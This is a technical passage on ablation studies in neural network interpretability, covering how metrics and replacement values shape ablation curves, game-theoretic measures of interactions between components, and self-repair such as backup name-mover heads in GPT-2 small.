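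Rumelhart and McClelland inferred distributed representation from gradual decline, while Veit and colleagues inferred something like a vote among many partly separate paths. Both groups reasoned that because one kind of system degrades smoothly, a system that degrades smoothly is probably of that kind. This inference works only if other kinds of system don't degrade smoothly. Morcos and colleagues later found that networks which generalise well depend less on single units, which fits either account.

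The distributed-representation and bag-of-heuristics accounts may be compatible. Hinton and colleagues, who first made graceful degradation an argument for distributed representation, described distributed memory in 1986 in terms close to a bag of heuristics. They suggested that one could think of it as "a very large set of plausible inference rules", with each connection standing for a small inference from one feature to another. A stable memory is then a pattern that violates these rules less than any similar pattern does.

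## Can the choice of metric or ablation method create a sudden drop?

Either the metric or the ablation method can create a sudden drop. Each removal weakens the voting network by the same amount, but its ablation curve can be a straight line, an S-shape or a sudden drop, depending on the metric. The ablation method determines which values replace the removed components. If later layers have never received such values, they may malfunction, and the resulting collapse looks just like the loss of an indispensable part.

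### One network, several curves

After $k$ removals the voting network's margin is $4.0 - 0.3k$. With only two possible answers, the softmax function turns this margin into a probability for the correct answer of

$$p(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4.0 - 0.3k)}}.$$

The table below shows six scores for the same removals. Cross-entropy is $-\ln p$. KL divergence measures how far the ablated network's probabilities have moved from the intact network's. A five-token answer counts as correct only if all five tokens are right. This happens with probability $p^5$, assuming that the margin is the same at all five positions and that the network samples each token from its probabilities.

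| Removed | Margin | Probability | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | All five tokens right | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.91 | right |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.67 | right |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.21 | right |
| 13 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.04 | right |
| 14 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.02 | wrong |
| 20 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 2.00 | under 0.01 | wrong |

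As before, the margin falls in a straight line and the answer flips at the fourteenth removal. The probability falls along an S-shaped curve, dropping by 0.006 at the first removal and by 0.07 at the fourteenth. The all-or-nothing score for five tokens falls from 0.91 to 0.21 by the tenth removal, although the correct token still has the highest probability at every position.

Whether the effects of removal look additive also depends on the score. Removing one component raises the cross-entropy by 0.006, so adding up the effects of 20 separate removals predicts a total rise of 0.13, but removing all 20 together raises it by 2.11. No component in this network can compensate for the loss of another, although such a large excess would normally suggest redundancy. KL divergence is misleading in the same way, because for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits.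 It is 0.0009 after one removal and 0.0039 after two.

Averaging over questions can smooth the accuracy curve again. If each removal lowers the margin on every question by 0.3, accuracy after $k$ removals is the share of questions whose intact margin exceeds $0.3k$. If the intact margins are spread evenly between 0 and 6, accuracy falls by a steady 5 points per removal. If they follow a bell curve centred on 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, accuracy is still 91% after 12 removals but only 5% after 15. Each removal has the same effect on the margins in both cases, so the difference in shape comes entirely from the choice of questions.

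### What each metric hides

Damage from separate ablations is most likely to add up when measured in logits, which are nearly linear in the final residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda say that most effects of replacing activations are additive in logits, and that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere. They recommend using several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

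The difference between two named answers' logits may not change when a third answer overtakes both. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, avoid this by subtracting the highest wrong answer's logit from the correct answer's logit. This difference can have a kink where a different wrong answer becomes the highest, so it may not be perfectly additive even if every logit is.

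Measuring effects by probability can hide components that hurt the network's performance. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied activation patching, which in their experiments is roughly ablation in reverse. They gave GPT-2 small a corrupted version of a John-and-Mary sentence, restored one attention head's original output, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. Two heads in this network lower the correct name's score, so restoring either one should reduce the name's probability. But the corruption had already cut that probability to 0.03, so it could hardly fall further. Restoring one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the effects of other heads. Both heads stood out when the effect was measured by logit difference. The same problem occurs at the end of an ablation curve, where further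 damage barely changes the probability of an already unlikely answer.

Cross-entropy has the opposite weakness, because it barely changes while the network is confident in the correct answer. Once that answer is improbable, cross-entropy rises almost as fast as the margin falls. KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, and Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits. But it is never negative, so an ablation that improves the answers looks like damage.

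Accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect when it starts near 0% or 100%. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), GPT-2 small scored 0% on simple addition and 99.5% on copying a repeated sequence of words. Ablation can't lower a score of zero, and a network that scores near 100% can lose much of its confidence without changing an answer. The log-probability of the correct answer still varied on both tasks. Similarly, ablation can lower OthelloGPT's logits while barely changing its accuracy.

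Accuracy is still worth measuring. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the nonlinear metric itself, such as whether a program passes its tests, and that many such tasks have no obvious continuous alternative. A sudden drop in accuracy can be a real change in what the network can do, but it doesn't show that the network's internal workings also failed all at once.

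### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, some machine learning researchers reported that language models acquire certain abilities suddenly as they grow, and called these abilities emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came mainly from the scoring. Their explanation is the same as in the five-token example, with model size in place of removals. If the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with size, the chance of getting $L$ tokens right is roughly that chance raised to the power $L$, which stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

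They tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly rather than in jumps. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give an answer either full marks or none.

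Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes, though some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score, a squared error in the probabilities, and still found a threshold with both. But both metrics depend on probabilities, which can change quickly while the logits change steadily, as the voting network shows.

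Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also used probability to measure abrupt jumps during training. They then took attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump and imposed them on the same heads in the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, which is much better evidence of an internal change than the jump itself.

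In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. They replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous counterpart, the largest loss on any token of the answer. At many model sizes, the results still fell into two clusters, successes and failures. Average accuracy rose more smoothly with size than the most common result did, so averaging hid real jumps, as it did with the bottleneck network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them.

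### What the replacement value does

Changing the metric won't help if the ablation itself disrupts the network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two effects of replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. "Spoofing" occurs when the new value gives later layers misleading information. Those layers may then process the input as if it were a different one, or the new value may conflict with the other components' outputs and produce a state that never occurred in training.

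Zero ablation is especially prone to this. Li and Subramani note that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 8 and 10, fixing it at 0 removes the same information about the input as fixing it at 9, but 0 is far outside the neuron's normal range. Resampling uses values the component takes on other inputs, and a component's mean is usually closer to its normal values than zero is.

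Optimal ablation instead searches for the constant that does the least harm. For a component $A$ it uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact network's output on input $x$, $M_A(x, a)$ is its output with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two differ. In practice, researchers start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent. With an exact optimum, no replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. Resampling, for example, produces an average of the damages from many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any damage beyond the optimum must therefore come from the replacement value and not from the missing information.

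That extra damage can be most of the total. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. On these figures, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation of a typical component came from spoofing.

Optimal ablation has drawbacks for drawing curves. The best constant for one component depends on which others are missing, so every point on the curve needs a new search. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits one constant per component in advance, using up to 1,000 training steps for each. These constants may not be the best ones once many components are removed. An optimized constant may also partly make up for the missing component, for example by favouring the most common answer, which would make the measured damage too low.

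The choice of ablation method can determine whether a model collapses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports tests that kept a circuit and ablated the rest of the network. With mean ablation, accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.68, depending on the model. With zero ablation, the larger models collapsed almost completely. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found zero ablation harsher than mean ablation, and its results more variable, so it uses zero ablation only as a sensitivity check.

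Some conclusions hold across ablation methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares zero, mean and resample ablation in a 32-billion-parameter model. Under all three, removing the neurons tied to a domain hurt performance in that domain more than removing another domain's neurons did, although the size of the damage varied. A ranking of components may therefore be more trustworthy than the height or steepness of a curve.

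The replacement value can also change whether damages appear to add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction between a component and the rest of the network. The limit shrinks as the replacement gets closer to the original value and as the score gets closer to a linear function of the residual stream. In six heads of GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the replacement and the original value. So a replacement far from the original value can make a network look less additive than a closer one does.

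### Disruption or lost function?

An intervention can combine neuron values that each occur normally into a state that does not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$, so that both $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ occur. Taking the first neuron's value from the first state and the second neuron's value from the second gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found that three widely used interventions on language models produced activations unlike the models' normal ones.

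Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which it is unusual. But it can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They built a small network in which one unit is inactive on every normal input, then altered the activations for one class to make the network choose the other. In one of the two test cases, the switch worked only because the inactive unit became active. A researcher who looked only at the answer would have attributed the switch to the network's normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that such interventions are useless, and they admit that they have no general test for harmful cases.

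Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, offer a direct way to separate disruption from lost function. Mean-ablating a block is equivalent to adding a vector to the residual stream that equals the block's average output minus its actual output. They compared this with adding the same vector after shuffling its entries. The shuffled vector has the same size and is added at the same place, but has no particular relation to what the block computed.

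In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier that mixes attention blocks with Mamba blocks, real and shuffled ablation lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Real ablation of a single block lowered it by an average of 0.34 points, and the shuffled version came within 0.05 points of that when averaged over the blocks. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version, so the test can detect lost function where it exists.

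When Kousar and Zia instead removed all the MambaVision blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single damages. Accuracy can exaggerate such compounding, as it does in the voting network, but the damage from the shuffled vectors compounded far less under the same scoring. So neither the metric nor the size of the disturbance seems enough to explain the group's importance, which single ablations had barely shown.

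A late collapse may therefore reflect more than disruption. One way to check is to draw a second curve using shuffled vectors. If both curves drop at the same point, the collapse gives little evidence about what the removed components did. The same question arises when a whole model collapses after losing a few parameters.

### What to report with an ablation curve

Huang's experiment shows how much the basic checks can matter. Existing code meant to zero one attention head instead zeroed part of the attention block's output after the heads had been mixed. The corrected code's results had a correlation of only 0.057 with the original's, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

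Huang then chose the five most important heads using half the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect, nor did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and became weaker in a larger run, so an effect much larger than that of random controls may still not be specific to the task.

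A published ablation curve should come with at least the following:

- Accuracy and a score that is close to linear in the logits, along with the distribution of intact margins. If only accuracy drops suddenly, the scoring may be responsible.
- Results from more than one ablation method. A collapse that occurs only with zero ablation is more likely to be disruption than lost function.
- Random controls that match the removed components in number, type and layer, and shuffled vectors that match the size of the disturbance.
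- The individual runs as well as their average.

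## How are interactions between components defined and measured?

A network has hundreds of components, which can interact in pairs, in larger groups, or only when some other component is missing. Cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players produce and share a payoff, offers a way to keep track of these interactions by treating the components as players and the network's performance as the payoff.

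Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components, and let $v(S)$ be the network's performance when the components in $S$ are in place and the experimenter has ablated all the others. Mathematicians call $v$ a set function, because it gives a number for every subset. Damage contains the same information, counted from the intact network:

$$D(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

A network with 20 components has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, values of $v$. An ablation curve for one order of removal includes 21 of them.

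### Two components

Suppose the components in some set $T$ are in place. The interaction between $i$ and $j$ is what $i$ adds when $j$ is present, minus what $i$ adds when $j$ is absent:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = \big[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\big] - \big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

An ablation experiment usually starts from the intact network, so $T$ is everything except $i$ and $j$. The researcher measures $D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\})$. Substituting the definition of damage shows this is the same quantity with the opposite sign. The table gives both versions for a network with two components, A and B.

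| Arrangement | Neither present | A only | B only | Both present | Interaction in $v$ | Interaction in damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (redundancy) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| AND (serial dependency) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Interactions have the same signs as before when measured in damage, and the opposite signs when measured in $v$. In the OR network, for example, B adds nothing once A is present, so the interaction in $v$ is negative.

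The measured effect of a single component also depends on the starting point. Restoring A to a fully ablated OR network raises performance by 1, but removing A from the intact network has no effect. In the AND network, restoring A alone has no effect, but removing it from the intact network lowers performance by 1. Chen and colleagues therefore combined removal and restoration experiments to tell the three types apart. By their analysis, removal identifies every part of an AND arrangement but not of an OR, and restoration does the reverse.

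The comparison also tests for additivity using only $2n + 2$ measurements for $n$ components. In an additive network, each component adds as much to the empty network as its removal takes from the intact one. A mismatch therefore rules out additivity, but a non-additive network can still pass the test because interactions can cancel.

### Three or more components

To handle larger groups, one works upwards from the smallest sets and gives each set whatever its subsets don't already explain. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, write this as

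$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T).$$

The first formula is the Möbius transform, and the second recovers $v$ from it. Game theorists call the terms $a(S)$ Harsanyi dividends. For a pair, the dividend is $v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$, the interaction between $i$ and $j$ when nothing else is present. A network is additive exactly when every dividend for two or more components is zero, leaving

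$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a(\{i\}).$$

The same decomposition works for damage, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply it to changes in a language model's logits in order to find backup heads. Writing $I(S)$ for the damage term of a set $S$, the results of Grabisch and colleagues imply that

$$I(S) = (-1)^{|S|+1} \sum_{T \supseteq S} a(T).$$

So the damage from removing one component is the sum of all the dividends that involve it. The factor in front reverses the sign for pairs but not for triples.

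The sign of a triple term is much less informative than the sign of a pair term. If any one of three components is enough, removing one or two causes no damage and removing all three causes damage of 1, so $I$ for the triple is 1 − 0 + 0 = +1. If the network needs all three, every removal causes damage of 1, and $I$ is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1 again. The pair terms for damage separate the two cases, since they are 0 in the first network and −1 in the second. But testing every pair isn't enough, because the pair terms are all 0 in the first network even though its three components are fully redundant.

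*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes dividends for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama and interprets consistently negative terms for triples as redundancy. Its payoff is the entropy of where the heads attend, so these aren't ablation results. The paper's formula for pairs also has the opposite sign to its general formula, and under the general formula three identical heads would have a positive triple term. The negative terms therefore don't establish redundancy, though the heads may be redundant.

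### A worked example

Suppose a model succeeds at a task if it has component C and at least one of A and B. C might be an attention head that reads a name from the residual stream, and A and B might be two earlier heads that can each write the name there.

| Components $S$ | $v(S)$ | Dividend $a(S)$ | Damage from removing $S$ | Damage term $I(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
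| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The pairs AC and BC each have a dividend of 1, because either pair succeeds while its members fail alone. With all three components present, those two dividends add up to 2, but performance is only 1. The triple's dividend corrects the double counting:

$$a(ABC) = 1 - (0 + 1 + 1) + (0 + 0 + 0) - 0 = -1.$$

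When interactions are measured in damage, the positive AB term shows that A and B are backups for each other. The AC term is zero, even though C is useless without input from A or B, because B can replace A while B is present. Once B is removed, A and C depend on each other completely, and the triple term of −1 reflects this dependence.

Here additivity fails for A and B, whose single damages add up to 0, although removing both causes a damage of 1. A researcher who checked only the full set would wrongly conclude that the network is additive, because the three single damages add up to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is exactly the damage from removing all three components.

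### What a Shapley value leaves out

Few researchers report dividends. Most report one number per component, and a common choice is the Shapley value. It is the average amount that a component adds to performance when the components join one at a time in random order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Reversing an order in which components are added gives an order in which they are removed. So a component's Shapley value is also the average drop in the ablation curve at the step that removes it, taken over all possible orders.

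In the example, A, B and C can arrive in six orders. C completes the task in the four orders where it doesn't come first. In the other two, C comes first, and A completes the task in one and B in the other. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 4/6 = 2/3 for C.

The dividends give the same answer and show what happened to the interactions. As *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) explains, the Shapley value adds up every dividend that involves the component, weighted inversely to the size of the set. In effect, each set divides its dividend equally among its members:

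$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A component's Shapley value doesn't show how much of it came from the component working alone and how much came from interactions. An additive network in which A, B and C contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 has the same Shapley values as the example. Removing A and B together would lower that network's performance by a third, but in the example it lowers performance to zero. Similarly, A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three two-component networks above (additive, OR and AND).

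Shapley values always add up to the network's total performance because their definition guarantees it, so this sum is not evidence that the network is additive. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes Shapley values as the coefficients of the best additive approximation to $v$ under a particular weighting of the subsets. An additive approximation exists for any network, so only the size of its errors bears on whether the network is additive.

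Averaging ablation curves over random orders hides interactions in much the same way. For example, suppose a network with four components scores one point if A and B are both present and another point if at least one of C and D is present. The first point depends on a serial dependency and the second on a redundancy. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 components in place, average performance is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The averaged curve is a straight line, although every component interacts with another.

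### Summarising interactions

An interaction index keeps some of this information by giving numbers to groups as well as to single components. There are several such indices because the rules that single out the Shapley value don't single out one index for groups. Those rules, or axioms, are as follows:

- Linearity: if performance is the sum of two scores, a component's value is the sum of its values for each.
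- Symmetry: components that play interchangeable roles get equal values.
- Dummy: a component that never changes performance gets zero.
- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four for single components. For groups, many indices do, so each proposal adds a further requirement.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens (1999) derived in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, is the oldest of the three main proposals. For a pair, it averages the interaction $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$ over all sets $T$ of other components, giving each size of $T$ equal total weight. In the example, each pair has only two such sets, since the third component is either absent or present.

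- For A and B, the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 without C, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 with it. The average is −1/2.
- For A and C, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 without B, and 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 with it. The average is +1/2.
- B and C have the same value as A and C, because A and B are interchangeable.

These values are measured in $v$, so their signs reverse when measured in damage. They become +1/2, −1/2 and −1/2, so A and B count as redundant and the other two pairs as serial.

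The extra requirement here is the recursive axiom, under which the interaction between A and B must equal A's Shapley value when B is always present, minus A's Shapley value when B is always absent. With B present, A never adds anything, so its value is 0. With B absent, neither A nor C adds anything without the other, so each gets 1/2. The difference is −1/2, as before. Adopting this axiom means giving up efficiency, because the three single values already sum to the whole performance of 1, and the pairs add another 1/2.

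Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, drop the recursive axiom and restore efficiency. The user chooses a maximum group size. Groups below that size get only their own dividends, and groups at that size also share the dividends of larger groups. The interaction distribution axiom requires that a pure interaction among a set of components give no credit to smaller groups below the maximum size. In the example, with a maximum size of two, the triple's dividend of −1 splits equally among the three pairs, so AB gets −1/3 and the other pairs get 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

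Tsai and colleagues' index, Faith-Shap, extends the idea of a best approximation. It fits $v$ as closely as possible using terms for single components and small groups. The fit uses the same weighting that produces the Shapley value and must be exact for the empty and the full network.

| Index | Extra requirement | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Recursive axiom | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
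| Shapley-Taylor | Interaction distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | Best approximation | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The three indices agree on the signs here, but they don't always. Tsai and colleagues give the example of 11 people working on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger group produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair, because any two people may fail to cooperate. One would expect an interaction of about −0.1 per pair, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. The Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. A researcher could therefore report redundancy, no interaction or cooperation from the same measurements, depending on the index.

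A pairwise index can also be zero even when interactions are strong. Dhamdhere and Sundararajan give the example of a majority vote. Suppose three rules each add 1 to the margin and the rival answer starts 1.5 ahead, so the network answers correctly if at least two rules remain. The margin is additive, but accuracy is not. For accuracy, any two rules have an interaction of +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two cases equally, so it is zero for every pair. The Shapley-Taylor index is 1/3 for each pair.

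Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions, and Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor judges single components by what they do on their own. The second objection seems more serious for ablation research, because a network with only one component left is very different from the network being explained. Applying Shapley-Taylor to damage instead of $v$ easily fixes this, because the single terms then become ordinary single-ablation damages. In the example, the single terms are 0, 0 and 1, and the pair terms are +2/3 for the backup pair AB and −1/3 for each of the other pairs.

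The choice of index matters less when values are available for groups of every size. Grabisch and colleagues prove that the full set of dividends and the full set of Shapley interaction indices each determine $v$ completely, and they give formulas for converting between them. Researchers lose information only when they stop at single components or pairs, as nearly all of them have to in practice.

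### Estimating Shapley values

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, far too many to measure $v$ for each. Measuring $v$ with each of the 10,296 pairs removed is feasible, and doing the same for the 487,344 triples might be feasible on a small test set, but these measurements cover only interactions measured from the intact network.

Shapley values are easier to estimate, because one can average over a sample of random orders. Their use in neural networks came from neuroscience. In *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed damaging many elements at once, in many combinations, and using Shapley values to calculate each element's contribution. This multi-perturbation analysis can detect the contribution of an element that has a backup, which damaging one element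 at a time would miss.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied Shapley values to the parts of vision models, a method known as Neuron Shapley. They introduced two shortcuts: to stop following a random order once enough components are missing, and to stop sampling a component once its value is clear enough for the purpose. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used both on XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 attention heads, which they had fine-tuned on two tasks using only English examples. They suspected that some heads specialise in certain languages and interfere with others. Shapley values are useful here because a head that does harm on average has a negative value.

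Researchers measured accuracy on 512 examples per language, estimated each head's value, and removed every head whose value was negative with high confidence. They didn't retrain the model. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, removing four heads raised English accuracy from 84.1% to 85.1%, and removing nine raised Chinese accuracy from 73.5% to 77.2%. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for all 14 other languages.

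The largest gain was in labelling parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 heads at random raised it to 55.3% on average, so perhaps two fifths of the gain didn't depend on which heads were removed.

These results show that the method finds harmful heads, but they provide little evidence about additivity. Held and Yang stopped following each order once fewer than half the heads remained, because they cared most about what a head does in a mostly intact network. Their figures are therefore not quite Shapley values, though they are arguably more relevant to pruning. Removing all the negative heads together also assumes that none of them becomes useful once the others are gone. The improved accuracy suggests that this assumption held well enough for up to 18 heads, but Held and Yang didn't compare the joint gain with the sum of the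 separate gains.

### Searching for interactions

Estimating interactions directly needs some assumption about which ones exist. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) gives a general way to approximate several of the indices, but it doesn't scale much beyond 20 components. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few elements. With 100 elements there are about 75 million groups of five, but *SPEX* needs only about 20,000 runs of the model to find the important interactions.

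SPEX looks for Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. The coefficient for a set $T$ compares average performance over the subsets that contain an even number of $T$'s members with the average over those that contain an odd number. For a pair, it compares subsets that contain both or neither with subsets that contain exactly one. As with dividends, a network is additive if every coefficient for two or more components is zero.

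Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to measurement noise than dividends. Calculating a dividend for ten components means adding and subtracting $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ measurements. If their errors are independent, the dividend's error is 32 times that of a single measurement. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so more measurements make it more precise. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier method based on dividends failed in practice because dividends amplify noise.

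The SPEX experiments tested for interactions between words, sentences and image patches in a model's input, not between the model's own components. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, SPEX identified "never fails" as an interaction, while methods that score words separately assigned positive sentiment to each word in the pair.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs to about a tenth by adding another assumption. They noticed that when a large group of inputs interacted strongly, its smaller subgroups usually did too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns because a tree that splits on A and then on B can capture an interaction between them. ProxySPEX runs the model on random subsets, trains a series of trees to predict the results, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

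Butler and colleagues also applied it to attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of three layers, one each from the beginning, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads per group. For each group, they zeroed 5,000 random sets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep, and tested the choice on the other 111 questions. At every level of pruning they tried, this choice preserved more accuracy than one based on a purely additive fit or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the variation in the last layers than in the first.

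The pruning result is good evidence that the interactions are real, because a model that includes them made better predictions on new questions. Their cause is less clear. Measuring accuracy can produce interactions by itself, as the majority vote shows. Butler and colleagues also scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to compensate for the missing ones, so keeping half the heads doubled the output of each. Removing any head therefore changed the contribution of every other head left in its layer, which would create interactions within layers even if the heads' outputs were otherwise additive. But they scaled heads this way at every depth, so the scaling doesn't obviously explain the increase towards the final layers.

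The sampling also affects the measured interactions, because a random subset keeps about half the heads. Nearly all of the 5,000 subsets would have kept between 33 and 63 of the 96. The measurements therefore describe interactions in a group of layers with about half its heads removed, often including the heads that a given head normally works with and those that can compensate for its loss.

Removing a random half of the components is also a poor way to find heavy redundancy. If any one of ten heads can do a job, the job fails only when all ten are removed, which happens in about one random subset in 1,024, or about five of the 5,000. A fit to those results would probably treat the ten heads as irrelevant.

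## What happens when other components compensate for the one removed?

Removing an attention head changes the inputs to components in later layers, so their outputs change too. Sometimes these changes offset part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair. The prediction about gradual and sudden failure assumed that self-repair doesn't happen. In language models, it happens often enough that the damage from removing a single head is a poor guide to what that head was doing.

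### A circuit with backups

The best-known case is the John-and-Mary task, which researchers call indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence names John twice and Mary once, and the model should end it with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. It preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which works in three main steps:

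1. Duplicate-token heads, along with some helpers, detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next heads away from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".

Two negative name movers work against the last step by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Zhang and Nanda could barely detect the effect of these two heads when they measured probability.

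Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers by mean ablation, and the margin fell by only 5%, although these heads look essential to the answer. They then looked for heads that had begun to affect the output directly and labelled the top eight "backup name movers". Four of these already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied the subject's name, which is the wrong answer here.

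### The Hydra effect

Measuring self-repair requires knowing how much damage the removal would have done without it. A component's direct effect is how much its output adds to the answer's logit if nothing else changes. Its total effect is how far the logit falls when a researcher removes it. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a component can also disrupt later components that use its output.

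In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they resample-ablated one layer at a time and measured every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation.

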